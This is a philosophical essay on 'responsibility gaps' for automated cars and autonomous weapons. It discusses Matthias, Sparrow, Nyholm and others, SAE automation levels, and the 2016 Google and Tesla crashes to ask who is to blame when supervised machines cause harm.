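# Human Supervisors and the Responsibility Gap in Automated Vehicles and Weapons

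## What a responsibility gap is, and who supervises an automated system

A responsibility gap occurs when a machine causes harm for which someone ought to be responsible, but nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004, writing about machines that learn, and Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. Other philosophers reply that people start, watch, command and update nearly all of these machines, so there is usually somebody to hold responsible. The disagreement is partly about what responsibility requires and partly about what those people can do.

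The philosopher Sven Nyholm (2017) begins *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* with two crashes in 2016, to which two companies reacted in nearly opposite ways.

On 14 February 2016, one of Google's self-driving test cars hit a city bus in Mountain View, California, while steering around sandbags in a wide lane. The car was moving at less than 2 miles per hour, according to Insurance Journal's *Google Takes Partial Blame After Self-Driving Car Hit Bus* (2016), and nobody was hurt. Google changed its software afterwards. It also accepted "some responsibility" because "if our car hadn't moved, there wouldn't have been a collision", as the BBC's *Google self-driving car hits a bus* reported. That is a rather weak reason, since the same is true of the bus. The test driver was in the car to supervise it and was the only person who could have intervened, but saw no reason to because, according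 to Google, the driver had also expected the bus to slow down and let the car in.

On 7 May, near Williston, Florida, a truck turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S running on Autopilot, a set of features that keep a car in its lane and adjust its speed. The car went under the trailer, and the car's driver, Joshua Brown, died. Tesla expressed sympathy but did not accept responsibility. Nyholm quotes the company as saying that the customer is "always in control and responsible". Those words do not appear in Tesla's statement as WRAL TechWire reprinted it, where Tesla instead cites the notice that drivers must accept before they can switch Autopilot on. The notice includes the words "you need to maintain control and responsibility for your vehicle". The difference matters because Nyholm's quotation is a claim that the driver had control, while the notice is an instruction to keep it,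 which a driver can fail to follow.

Fortune (2017) reported that Brown had his hands on the wheel for just 25 seconds of a 37-minute stretch of the drive. The US road-safety regulator found no defect in the car, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, found that the car's design contributed by allowing Brown to disengage from driving for long periods. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* also lists the truck driver's failure to yield and Brown's inattention through "overreliance on vehicle automation". Identifying these causes does not settle who is to blame, and Brown, the most obvious candidate, was the only person who died.

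### Gaps, accidents and missing culprits

According to Da Silva's *Responsibility Gaps* (2024), a responsibility gap exists when strong intuitions call for more responsibility for a harm than the leading theories of responsibility can assign to people. Many harms for which nobody is to blame involve no such gap. If a storm destroys a house after everyone took reasonable precautions, the owner may want a culprit, but all sides accept that it would be unreasonable to expect one.

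Da Silva sharpens the boundary with a three-part test from Johannes Himmelreich. There is a responsibility gap only if something with at least minimal agency did the harm, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. A flood fails the test because it is not an agent. Some machine harms fail it too. If a child runs out from between parked cars, too close for any driver to stop, and an automated car hits the child, the case is a pure accident because a human driver would not have been to blame.

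A gap also differs from a case where someone is responsible but nobody can find them. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, gives the example of stepping in chewing gum. Whoever dropped it deserves a reprimand but is long gone. The chapter gives a similar treatment to the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had also made mistakes. On the chapter's view, several people were responsible, and the difficulty is working out who was responsible for what.

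Da Silva, however, reports that the philosopher Philip Pettit uses the same ferry as an example of a gap, because the courts could not identify any individual who was seriously enough at fault. Both readings are possible because people can be responsible to different degrees. If ten people each made a small mistake, one reading is that it is merely hard to work out who was responsible, and the other is that their combined blame is less than the disaster warrants. The same ambiguity will arise for any machine that many people build and supervise.

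### Control, knowledge and earlier choices

Philosophers usually name two conditions that a responsible person must meet. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, put them as the ability to know what one is doing and the ability to exercise competent control over it. For harm by a machine, the control condition is the requirement that the person could have made a relevant difference to what happened. How much of a difference is enough is a contested matter. The knowledge condition is the requirement that the person knew, or should have known, enough about what was happening or at risk. (Vallor and Vierkant themselves doubt that these conditions pick out anything special about machines, since psychological experiments suggest that people often lack knowledge of, and control over, their own actions.)

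Under the "should have known" condition, a driver who runs a red light and causes a crash cannot escape blame by pleading ignorance of the rule, because knowing the rule is part of a driver's duty. Some philosophers, whom the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* calls "strong internalists", read the condition much more strictly. They hold that blame must always go back to a moment when the person consciously believed that they were acting wrongly. For example, a pilot might begin her take-off without realising that the gust lock, which holds the control surfaces still on the ground, is on. For a strong internalist, she is to blame only if she is to blame for not knowing, and that requires an earlier moment of conscious wrongdoing, such as skipping a check while thinking that she ought not to. Several strong internalists admit that such moments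 are rare. If they are right, a good deal of ordinary inattention at the controls is blameless, with or without automation.

A person can fail both conditions at the moment of harm and still be responsible. A drunk driver who swerves into a cyclist may be unable to steer well and may not have seen the cyclist. But earlier that evening, while sober, the driver knew how alcohol affects driving and chose to drink with the car parked outside. Indirect responsibility is responsibility for a harm that one could not prevent at the time, based on an earlier choice that one did control. Philosophers call following responsibility back to that choice "tracing". *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives a similar example of a driver with epilepsy who knows the risk of a seizure, drives anyway, and injures a cyclist during one.

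Tracing gives no grounds for blaming a driver who has a first seizure at the wheel, or one whose drink a stranger had spiked, because neither had any reason beforehand to expect trouble. The same reasoning applies to automated cars. A driver who has not looked at the road for several minutes may have no time to brake when a truck appears. Whether the driver is to blame then depends on the earlier decision to look away, and on what the driver had reason to believe about the car at that point.

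### Kinds of responsibility

"Responsibility" also refers to several different demands, and people can meet some without meeting others. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four such demands in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*.

Culpability is blameworthiness for wrongdoing, and it depends on intention, knowledge or control. An example of a gap in culpability is an avoidable crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented. The driver, the carmaker, a software supplier, a separate machine-learning company and the agency that licenses drivers may all have contributed, and each may have a legitimate excuse.

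Moral accountability is the duty to explain one's reasons and actions to other people. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic program and cannot tell a patient why it produced its result falls short of this duty, but does not necessarily deserve blame. Public accountability is the duty of public bodies to explain their actions to a forum that can question and judge them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite private contractors who could not or would not disclose why the welfare software they supplied to some US states had failed.

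Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to promote certain shared goals, which for the makers and users of automated systems include preventing harm. People can fall short because they do not recognise the duty, or because they recognise it but lack the skill or will to act on it. Even before a new weapon has hurt anyone, there is a gap if the soldiers using it know they must do so lawfully but have too little training or cannot resist pressure from their superiors.

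Legal liability to pay is also distinct from blame, since the law can make a company compensate victims whether or not anyone there did wrong. Vallor and Vierkant imagine an autonomous vehicle that ploughs through a crowded homeless camp to avoid a traffic jam. A fine on the company would settle the liability, but they think it would not satisfy the victims or society's sense of justice. Conversely, a driver may be plainly to blame but have no money or insurance to compensate the victims. After the Mountain View crash, Google explained what had happened and changed its software. This partly met the demands for accountability and active responsibility, but it did not settle whether anyone there deserved blame.

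Da Silva objects to calling all of these responsibility gaps, because they have different causes and may need different remedies. Rules that force companies to explain their software, for example, might help the public a good deal without reducing a gap in culpability. The objection to the label seems fair, though Matthias and Sparrow were mainly worried about culpability. It also means that anyone who claims to have closed "the" gap needs to specify which one.

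### Who supervises

In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US military, told commanders that humans supervise all machines to some degree. Nyholm quotes this remark to support his thesis that the supervisors are usually responsible. Vallor and Vierkant make the related point that when a machine performs a task by itself, people are no longer in the loop for that task, but the system still depends on those who develop, deploy and regulate it.

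"To some degree" covers very different jobs. An operator is a person who watches or directs an automated system while it runs and may be able to intervene. A manager is a person or organisation that decides where, when and how to use a system, how to staff it, and when to update or withdraw it.

| Supervisor | Typical power over the system | Operator or manager |
|---|---|---|
| Driver of a partly automated car | Can brake, steer or switch the automation off at any moment | Operator |
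| Test driver | Can take over a car that a company is still developing | Operator |
| Remote assistant | Sends instructions, which the car then carries out | Operator |
| Operating company | Decides where the cars run, who watches them and when to withdraw them | Manager |
| Weapon operator | Approves an attack, or watches and can call it off | Operator |
| Commander | Sets the goals and decides whether to use the weapon | Manager, sometimes also operator |
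| Developer | Designs the system and updates it in the light of its performance | Manager |

Nyholm counts developers as supervisors because engineers monitor how the cars perform and change the software or hardware when they are dissatisfied. This stretches the ordinary sense of "supervise". Engineers can change how the cars drive in the future, but they can affect a crash in progress only through what they did or neglected to do beforehand, so their responsibility for it will normally be indirect.

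SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out the standard six-level scale that engineers use for cars. Level 0 means no driving automation. At Level 1 the system helps with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both, but the human is still driving and must watch the road throughout. At Level 3 the system does all the driving under certain conditions, and a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no such person within its limited area of service, and a Level 5 system needs none anywhere. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, sums up Levels 0 to 2 for the public as "You Drive, You Monitor".

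The important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. In SAE International's interview *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), Barbara Wendling, chair of the committee behind the standard, insisted that there is nothing in between. A car that handles everything but sometimes fails, so that the person has to keep paying attention, is Level 2. Autopilot is Level 2. A Level 3 car has to deal with urgent situations itself before it hands over control, because nobody can safely take over in the middle of one.

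Wendling also distinguished remote driving from remote assistance. In remote driving, someone in the fleet's operations centre might use a joystick to steer a driverless car around a double-parked vehicle. In remote assistance, they would send the car instructions and leave the manoeuvre to it.

The levels describe the role that the designers intend each party to play. The standard makes explicit that a driver who ignores the road still has the role of driver. A car's level therefore shows who had the duty to watch the road, but not whether that person was able to.

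Supervisors also differ in what happens if they do nothing. Some must approve each action. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* describes a drone that searches for a terror suspect by itself, but whose user assesses the result and decides whether to fire. If the user falls asleep, the drone does not fire. The driver of a Level 2 car only watches, but can stop the car or take over. If the driver falls asleep, the car may well carry on, so a lapse of attention is much more dangerous in someone who watches than in someone whose approval the machine needs.

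Approval also has a weakness. In the chapter's example, a manufacturing error has made the drone's information wrong, and the user, who has little else to go on, orders the killing of the wrong person. Researchers have named the human failings that tend to accompany these two arrangements. Automation complacency means that people monitor a machine less closely when it usually works well, and the NTSB's account of the Florida driver comes close to describing it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it, which can reduce approval to pressing a button.

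## The argument that nobody can fairly be blamed

If people tend to watch reliable machines badly and to accept their output unchecked, it may be unfair to blame them when a machine does harm. The case for a wide responsibility gap goes further and extends the same excuse to everybody else involved. No single author defends all of it, but the main works add up to roughly this:

1. It is fair to blame people for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could know the relevant facts.
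2. The makers of a machine that learns, or that chooses for itself, cannot predict or control what it will do.
3. Neither can the people who switch it on or send it into action.
4. Nobody can make up for this by supervising the machine, because it is too fast or too well informed for a person to check, or because it fails too rarely for a person to stay alert.
5. It makes no sense to blame the machine itself.
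6. Such machines will sometimes do things for which a human being would deserve blame.

Therefore, machines will cause some harms for which somebody ought to be responsible, but for which nobody can fairly be blamed.

### Machines whose rules change in use

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias starts with how people ordinarily divide responsibility between makers and users. Users learn from an operating manual what a device will do, which gives them control over it, and by using it as instructed they accept responsibility for the results. For a familiar object, the manual can be unwritten. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because people don't expect candles to explode.

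Learning machines upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that photographs the ground it crosses, records how hard each crossing was, and uses these records to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole, though the operator on Earth gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and correctly implemented, and that the rover acted on experience that it had gathered on Mars and that was not in the original program.

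The problem is more serious for some types of program than for others. If a system follows written rules, a programmer can read and correct them. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so people have to test it to find out what it will do. In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error. It may continue to do so in service, which makes some errors there unavoidable. Matthias's example is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that the executive misses an important meeting.

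Matthias considers having a person supervise the machine, but claims that this is impossible in more and more situations, "either in principle or for economic reasons". The machine may handle too many variables too quickly for a person to follow, like the computer that runs sixteen lifts in a ninety-floor building, or the one that controls a nuclear power plant. Or it may have better information than its operator, as with a radar-based flight control system, or a program that diagnoses lung cancer from biopsy images in rural areas with no senior pathologist. If experts were available to check every diagnosis, nobody would need the program.

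Matthias also thinks it is unrealistic to give up such machines. Planetary exploration, traffic control and automated diagnosis are too complicated for simple programs whose behaviour people can verify, and most citizens would not accept leaving these tasks undone. He concludes that law and moral practice must address the gap, but he does not say how.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, draws the opposite practical conclusion, that armies should not use such machines at all. On his view, a war is just only if somebody can be responsible for the deaths in it. An army that ignores this requirement treats its enemies like vermin and leaves their relatives with no answer about who killed them and why. He accepts that occasional accidents, though regrettable, do not rule a weapon out, but he rejects weapons whose killings typically leave nobody responsible.

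Sparrow's test case is an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. Nothing has malfunctioned. Perhaps the aircraft's software calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did the same would face a war-crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom to charge for the aircraft's attack.

The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and then those who send it into battle anyway take on the responsibility. Sparrow's more important reason for not blaming the programmers is that an autonomous machine can make choices they did not predict or encourage, especially if it learns from experience. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

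Sparrow thinks a commanding officer is responsible for the deaths caused by a merely unreliable weapon, just as an officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that a shell will land off target. He puts the autonomous weapons of 2007 in that class. But once a weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it, and in his view it becomes unfair at some point to blame the officer for the deaths.

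As for the machine, Sparrow argues that we can hold something responsible only if we can imagine punishing it, and that punishment requires a capacity to suffer. Damaging a robot might satisfy an urge for revenge, but it would be punishment only if we would feel that we had seriously wronged the robot if it turned out to be innocent. A machine that could suffer in that way would be a moral person, so sending it to war would defeat the purpose of building it, which was to avoid risking soldiers' lives.

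Sparrow compares these robots to child soldiers, who act independently enough that their commanders do not control them, but who are too young to bear full responsibility. The comparison is rather awkward for him, since most people would blame the officer who sent the child to fight. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses the same example to argue that the officer is responsible.

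Two of Sparrow's excuses are also in tension. He excuses programmers who gave a warning because the officer takes on the known risk, but then excuses the officer because the machine made the choice. If the officer cannot take on the risk, it is hard to see why warning the officer should excuse the programmers. Sparrow could still excuse them for his other reason, the machine's autonomy. In an endnote he concedes that people can share some responsibility for an autonomous agent's actions, for example by creating the circumstances in which it acts. That seems to reduce his conclusion from "nobody is responsible" to "nobody is fully responsible".

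### Drivers who cannot keep watch

*Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, 2014) discusses cars that drive themselves at least as safely as an average person. One way to hold users responsible is to give them a duty to watch the road and intervene. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin think this is legitimate as long as it works. For example, if automation cut accidents by 15 percent and watchful users would cut deaths by another 15 percent, users ought to watch.

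Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin doubt that human supervision of automated cars would work for long. German cars had about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and 2009. If an automated car had one every 2 million kilometres, someone who travelled 15,000 kilometres a year would have to keep watch for about 130 years, on average, before an accident happened. They also quote early evidence from an empty test track, where a quarter of the people in partly automated cars read while the car drove, even with a researcher present. And a user who does pay attention may take over when nothing is wrong and cause a crash. If people typically cannot prevent these crashes, then it is false that their inattention killed anyone, and a state that convicts them for it is guilty of a kind of defamation.

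The German figure counts crashes, but a car may need its supervisor to step in far more often than it would crash without one. The argument therefore applies best to cars that drive very well, and much less well to a Level 2 car whose driver regularly has to correct its mistakes.

Another option is to drop users' duty to watch the car and instead blame them for choosing to use it, since they knew that it might hit somebody. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reject this because it depends on moral luck, the idea that chance can affect how much blame a person deserves. The philosopher Thomas Nagel defends moral luck with the example of a driver who goes too fast and kills a child who runs into the road. Nagel thinks this driver deserves much more blame than one who drives just as fast when nobody runs into the road, but that a driver who was entirely without fault would deserve no blame, even if the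 child died.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reply that no driver is entirely without fault, because every trip puts other people at some risk. If the slightest fault is enough for luck to increase a driver's blame, even the most careful driver who kills someone is greatly to blame, which Nagel himself would not accept. They conclude that the user whose automated car crashes did the same as every other user and was merely unlucky. They would therefore have all users share the costs through a tax or compulsory insurance, perhaps based partly on the miles driven. Their proposal covers only cars that are well maintained, up to date and free of tampering. It holds users responsible for taking part in a risky practice, which does not imply that they did anything blameworthy.

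This leaves a smaller gap than it appears to. The luck argument shows at most that the unlucky user is no more to blame than the lucky ones, and all of them might be slightly to blame. It also does not excuse the manufacturers. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin want to limit manufacturers' liability mainly because heavy liability could hold back cars that would save lives. That is a reason not to make a company pay, but it does not show that the company is blameless. They would still hold a company liable for knowingly selling a car with a major safety defect, as with the Ford Pinto.

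### The wish to punish

A tax or an insurance fund can pay a victim's bills, but it does not give the victim anyone to punish. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), thinks this is the harder problem. A retribution gap exists when people want someone punished for harm a machine caused, but no one deserves punishment.

Danaher starts from the psychological claim that people who suffer harm look for a culprit, and will punish someone who breaks a group's norms even when doing so leaves them worse off. He cites Carlsmith and Darley's finding that people tend to match punishment to how wrong the act was and how blameworthy the offender is, even if they say they favour deterrence. As robots do more, they will cause more harm, and people will want to punish someone for it. But robots probably lack the mental capacities that culpability requires, and their makers will often have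 neither intended the harm nor been reckless about it. Large teams build these machines, so even where the makers deserve some blame, each person's share may be far too small to match the harm.

One objection is that if nobody deserves punishment, then nobody is escaping it, and nothing has gone wrong. Danaher accepts that a strict retributivist (someone who thinks that wrongdoers should be punished because they deserve it) would see it this way. But he worries that frustrated people may find scapegoats or lose faith in the law, though he adds that their frustration could also help those who want to move away from retributive punishment. According to Da Silva, Danaher has since argued that some responsibility gaps are desirable, because handing a tragic choice to a machine can spare people the burden of making it.

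A retribution gap can exist without a responsibility gap. Danaher holds that retributive blame requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence, so ordinary negligence is not enough. If an operator glances away for slightly too long and someone dies, the operator may be responsible for the death and owe the family an apology, yet not deserve the punishment the family wants.

### When somebody is supervising

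Adding a supervisor leaves much of the argument unchanged. Blame still requires control and knowledge, the makers still cannot predict everything a learning machine will do, and punishing the machine is still pointless. But users lack control of the machine only if they also cannot stop it, so the argument depends heavily on the premise that supervision is impossible or useless.

Most of these authors limit that premise themselves. Danaher says that remotely controlled machines create no gap, because their human controllers can be blamed. When he argues that nobody deserves punishment, he considers manufacturers and programmers, but not someone watching the machine as it runs. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept that people have a duty to intervene while they can still do so effectively.

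Sparrow says that requiring a human to approve any use of lethal force would avoid his problem in the short to medium term. In 2002, the manager of the US Army's Future Combat Systems project, which was to include robotic weapons, assured him that human approval would be required. Sparrow expects the requirement to be dropped eventually, because battles are getting faster, enemies can attack the communication links, and weapons that wait for approval will be at a disadvantage against weapons that do not. This forecast may well be right, but governments and commanders would be the ones deciding to drop the requirement, and one could blame them for that decision. His other worry seems more serious for the supervised case. A fighter pilot may make the final decision to fire but rely on a computer to tell friend from foe, and it is unclear how far the pilot is responsible if the computer is wrong.

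Matthias makes the strongest claim about supervision. His examples show that people often cannot check a machine's decisions one by one, but a supervisor does not always need to. Nobody can follow every calculation of a power plant's control computer, but the staff can shut the plant down if the temperature climbs. A car's navigation computer may have more information about the route than the driver, but the driver can see that the road ahead is flooded. This kind of supervision fails when there is no sign of trouble, or when the sign comes too late for a person to react. Whether that is the case has to be established for each machine.

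Even when a shortage of money or experts stands in the way of supervision, somebody has still decided to run the machine without a supervisor. The designers of the lung-cancer program made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and, as a trade-off, guarded much less against false alarms. A clinic could therefore ask a distant pathologist to review only the positive results. If the clinic could afford this and did not bother, Matthias's argument gives no reason to excuse it.

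A similar point applies to his claim that we cannot do without these machines. Perhaps society as a whole cannot, but that does not mean a particular commander had to send a particular weapon into a crowded town.

### Prediction and foresight

The argument also relies on inferring "nobody could foresee the harm" from "nobody could fully predict what the machine would do", but these are different claims. With the lung-cancer program, nobody can predict which healthy patients will get a false diagnosis, but the programmer, who chose to err in that direction, knows that some will. Matthias may be right that the programmer is blameless, but if so, it is because the choice was a good one, not because the errors were unforeseeable.

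In a footnote, Matthias argues that statistical prediction does not help with the question of responsibility, because knowing that 97 percent of lifts run almost perfectly is no guarantee against errors. But we regularly blame people for taking risks without any guarantee of the outcome, as we blame the drunk driver who did not know that there would be a cyclist. Nyholm argues that someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm is responsible for the harm it does, however unpredictable it is. Similarly, in Sparrow's discussion of artillery, unpredictability alone does not excuse the officer. Nyholm infers that any responsibility gap must come from the machine's being an agent in its own right, and replies that such machines normally act under human supervision.

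To be responsible for a harm, a person has to foresee what kind of harm it will be, not when and where it will happen. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* applies this to the user of a self-driving car, who cannot know when it will crash but should know that it might hit a cyclist. The chapter accepts that there may still be a gap where nobody could have foreseen the consequences. The best candidate among Matthias's examples is probably an imagined version of Sony's robot dog AIBO, which learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a small child. Few parents would expect a toy to invent a new way of walking, but a manufacturer that designed it to experiment with its gait might reasonably have expected an accident of this kind. Even here, then, the harm may have been foreseeable to someone.

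Foreseeing a risk is not enough to make someone blameworthy, however. Someone who uses an automated car because it is safer than driving themselves can foresee that it may one day kill a pedestrian, and may still have made the right choice. If the car does kill someone, the user had no chance to intervene, and the manufacturer took every reasonable precaution, it is hard to find anyone who did wrong. The case for a responsibility gap is strongest here, although some philosophers would call such a death an accident.

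## The argument that supervisors and managers are responsible

The case for a wide responsibility gap depends on machines acting by themselves while the people around them are absent or unable to intervene. Nyholm thinks this is wrong about nearly all the cars and weapons that people actually build. He agrees that such machines are agents of a kind, but thinks they act together with the people who start, supervise and manage them, and that those people are responsible for the results. The hard question is usually which of those people is most responsible.

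### Four kinds of agency

Nyholm complains that philosophers attribute agency to machines without asking what kind of agency it is. They write that cars will make life-and-death decisions, or that weapons will choose their own targets. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh even says that someone who uses an automated car transfers all agency to it. Nyholm's own approach is to look at which functions a machine can perform. (A more traditional approach would ask whether it has intentions or acts for reasons. He has no objection to that in general, but thinks functions are a better place to start with robots.) He distinguishes four kinds of agency, from the simplest to the most sophisticated:

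1. Basic agency means pursuing a goal in a way that responds to one's surroundings. Philip Pettit's example is a robot that wanders around a room looking for objects of a certain shape, and moves any that it finds into a bucket.
2. Principled agency means pursuing a goal within rules, as football players do when they try to score without breaking the rules of the game.
3. Supervised and deferential agency means pursuing a goal within rules while an authority watches who can stop the agent or take over. A referee has some of this power over the players.
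4. Responsible agency means pursuing a goal within rules while being able to understand criticism, and either changing course or defending one's actions with reasons that other people could accept.

An automated car has at most supervised and deferential agency. It uses its sensors and an internal model of its surroundings to reach a destination while following the traffic rules. Someone can always overrule it, either the person in the car or the engineers who update it. But it cannot discuss why it braked late or take responsibility for it. Nyholm says much the same about military robots, because commanders and engineers monitor their performance and can modify them or stop using them. The short name "supervised agency" comes from *Instrumental Robots* (2020) by Köhler, who objects that such machines are better seen as instruments than as partners.

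Three of the rungs on this ladder describe what an agent can do, but supervised agency also depends on what somebody else can do. If the only person able to stop a car falls asleep, the car has the same abilities as before, but it is no longer clear that anyone is supervising it. Nyholm acknowledges that supervised agency is partly a relation to other agents. We therefore have to examine the people as well as the machine to tell whether it has this kind of agency.

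### Supervision and collaboration

Supervision alone does not make two agents partners. Nyholm gives the example of a small child, who, like the car, can pursue goals and follow rules but is not yet a responsible agent. A child who plays with toys while a parent watches is acting individually, because the game was the child's own idea. But if the parent tells the child to rake leaves and watches to make sure it is done properly, the two are collaborating because the parent set the goal, even if the child does most of the work.

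By this test, an automated car always collaborates. The traveller, not the car, decides to go to the grocery store, and designers and lawmakers decide how the car should treat safety and the rules of the road. Nyholm concludes that the car, unlike the child, is incapable of individual agency. A military robot likewise serves goals that its commanders chose.

Setting the goal probably matters less than this suggests. Suppose the child who is playing throws a wooden block at a baby, and the parent saw it coming and could easily have stopped it. The parent is to blame, although the game was the child's idea. Suppose instead that the child who is raking leaves suddenly swings the rake at a passer-by. If the child had never done anything like it and it was over in a second, most people would not blame the parent much, although the raking was the parent's idea. In both cases, blame depends on whether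 the parent could have prevented the injury and had reason to expect it, which are the control and knowledge conditions again. Calling the relationship a collaboration gives us a reason to look for a responsible person near the machine, but it does not establish that this person meets the conditions.

### The bank robbery, the cars and the robots

Nyholm applies his account to five cases. In the first, an adult and a child rob a bank. The robbery is the adult's idea, but the child holds the gun and does most of the work. The adult supervises and would start giving orders if necessary. The adult is responsible because he or she started and managed the robbery and is the only fully responsible moral agent of the two.

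The first car case is modelled on the Tesla crash in Florida. A person travelling in a car in autopilot mode supervises the driving and would take over or give the car different instructions if needed. Nyholm holds this person responsible as an active supervisor, and Tesla also held the person in the car responsible.

The second car case is closer to Google's crash with the bus. The car's makers monitor how it performs and regularly update its hardware and software so that it drives as they think it should. Here Nyholm regards the people who make and update the car as mainly responsible.

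Nyholm describes two corresponding military cases. In one, commanding officers set a robot's goals and will stop using it if it does not help achieve them. Nyholm holds the officers responsible for the same reason he holds the driver responsible. In the other, the robot's designers also pay attention to whether the officers are happy with it, and update it to suit them. The officers and designers then both bear significant responsibility, and the question becomes which group bears more. He contrasts these cases with one in which a robot magically appears on a battlefield and joins the fighting. There might really be a responsibility gap in that case, because nobody would have sent the robot or be in charge of it.

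The bank robbery example shows that people are responsible for wrongs they get a less responsible partner to commit, but it does not show that they are responsible for whatever the partner does by mistake, which is what Nyholm needs. The adult wants the bank to be robbed, whereas someone who sends a car for groceries does not want it to hit a cyclist. If the child's gun went off by accident and killed a cashier, we would certainly blame the adult for that too, but the reason would be that giving a child a loaded gun is reckless. Someone who uses a car that drives better than most people has not been reckless in that way.

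Sparrow's aircraft, which bombs surrendering soldiers, falls in between. Its commanders wanted it to kill people, but not soldiers who were surrendering. If they had sent it out to kill surrendering soldiers, the comparison with the robber would be exact. But if they had ordered it to attack only soldiers who were still fighting, their responsibility again depends on whether they could have prevented the attack or should have expected it.

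### Five questions and what they leave open

Nyholm does not offer a formula for dividing responsibility. He suggests questions to ask about each car that is driving itself, and a matching set for military robots:

1. Under whose supervision and control is it operating?
2. Who can currently start it, take it over, or at least stop it?
3. Whose preferences about how it should drive does it follow?
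4. Who is better placed to observe what it actually does on the road?
5. Who understands how it works, at least on a "macro-level"?

The questions about supervising and stopping the car concern control, and those about observing and understanding it concern knowledge. The question about preferences concerns neither directly, but it helps identify who chose how the car generally drives, such as how much room it leaves for a bus, even if that person is nowhere near the car.

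In the Florida crash, some answers point to the driver and others to Tesla. Joshua Brown, the driver, could have braked, and he was better placed than anyone at Tesla to see a truck crossing the road in front of him. Tesla knew far more about how Autopilot worked and had decided how it would behave, including how long it would let a driver ignore the road. The questions identify the relevant people and what each could do, but not how much weight to give each answer, so someone already inclined to blame either the driver or the company could use them to support that view.

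Nyholm acknowledges this difficulty. He imagines someone who owns a car that its manufacturer still monitors and updates. The owner decides where to go and the company determines how the car gets there, so the car is in a sense collaborating with both. Nyholm does not try to settle which of them is more responsible, or for which aspects of the car's behaviour. The Google crash was simpler because the test driver was part of the organisation that developed the car. He thinks armies are simpler too, because everyone involved is clearly part of the same enterprise.

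He also says that people have responsibilities because of their roles and the things they own, not only because of what they directly control. This seems right, but ownership supports some kinds of responsibility better than others. Owning a car can be a good reason to make someone maintain it, insure it, or pay for the damage it does. It is a poor reason to blame an owner who was asleep at home when a well-maintained car hit somebody. Roles are a more promising basis for blame, because a role can include a duty to watch the machine or investigate complaints about it, and a person who neglects such a duty has done something wrong.

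Nyholm accepts that there could be real responsibility gaps if people lost control of advanced robots and could not stop them, but he does not analyse such cases. He argues that worries about them should not shape our view of machines we can control, and that it is imperative to build cars and weapons that people can control and can update or at least stop.

But this concession may cover more cases than it seems to. Nyholm seems to have in mind robots that escape human control altogether, but a car could be out of anyone's control for only two seconds and kill a pedestrian in that time. He would probably still count the car as a machine that we can control, because he includes indirect control and its makers can update it, even though nobody could have saved the pedestrian. Nyholm therefore needs to say more about what each supervisor can do, and when.

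### A driver who would take over

Nyholm stipulates that the driver in his first car case "would take over" if needed. This is fair enough in a thought experiment, but his argument depends heavily on it.

Taken literally, the stipulation that the driver would take over whenever needed makes it hard to blame the driver for anything. Such a driver would prevent every crash that a driver can prevent. The only crashes left would be those in which taking over came too late or made no difference, and it would be unfair to blame the driver for those. We most want to blame drivers for crashes in which they could have taken over but did not, and in those crashes the stipulation is false.

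Nyholm also gives a weaker version, in which the driver would take over if they found it necessary. Such a driver can misjudge whether it is necessary, as Google's test driver did in expecting the bus to give way. Whether that driver was at fault depends on how reasonable the expectation was. The description fits Brown badly because he was inattentive. So although Nyholm modelled this case on the Tesla crash, it better describes Google's driver.

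If a driver would not have taken over, the driver's responsibility depends on the reason. A driver who could have kept watch but preferred to read is still indirectly responsible, and arguably more to blame than an attentive driver who misjudged a bus. But if hardly anyone could have stayed alert through hours of uneventful driving, the driver may have done nothing worse than agree to an unreasonable task. In that case, Nyholm's questions lead to the people who designed the task and had evidence of how drivers were coping with it. Crash investigations and experiments with real drivers can help establish which description is right, a question that the definition of a supervisor does not settle.

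Nyholm's view is consistent with a driver's inattention if the driver or the carmaker is to blame for it. The inattention would be a counterexample only if the driver could not have kept watch and the designers had made a reasonable decision on the evidence they had. The stipulation that the person in the car is a capable supervisor hides this possibility.

### Stopping one harm and stopping the next

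The officers in Nyholm's first military case have a different power from the driver. They will stop using the robot if it performs badly. Suppose a robot guarding a supply route fires on an ambulance on Monday morning, and its commander hears about it that evening. If the commander leaves the robot in place and it fires on another ambulance on Thursday, the commander is plainly responsible for the second attack. But the power to withdraw the robot after a bad result could not have prevented the first attack.

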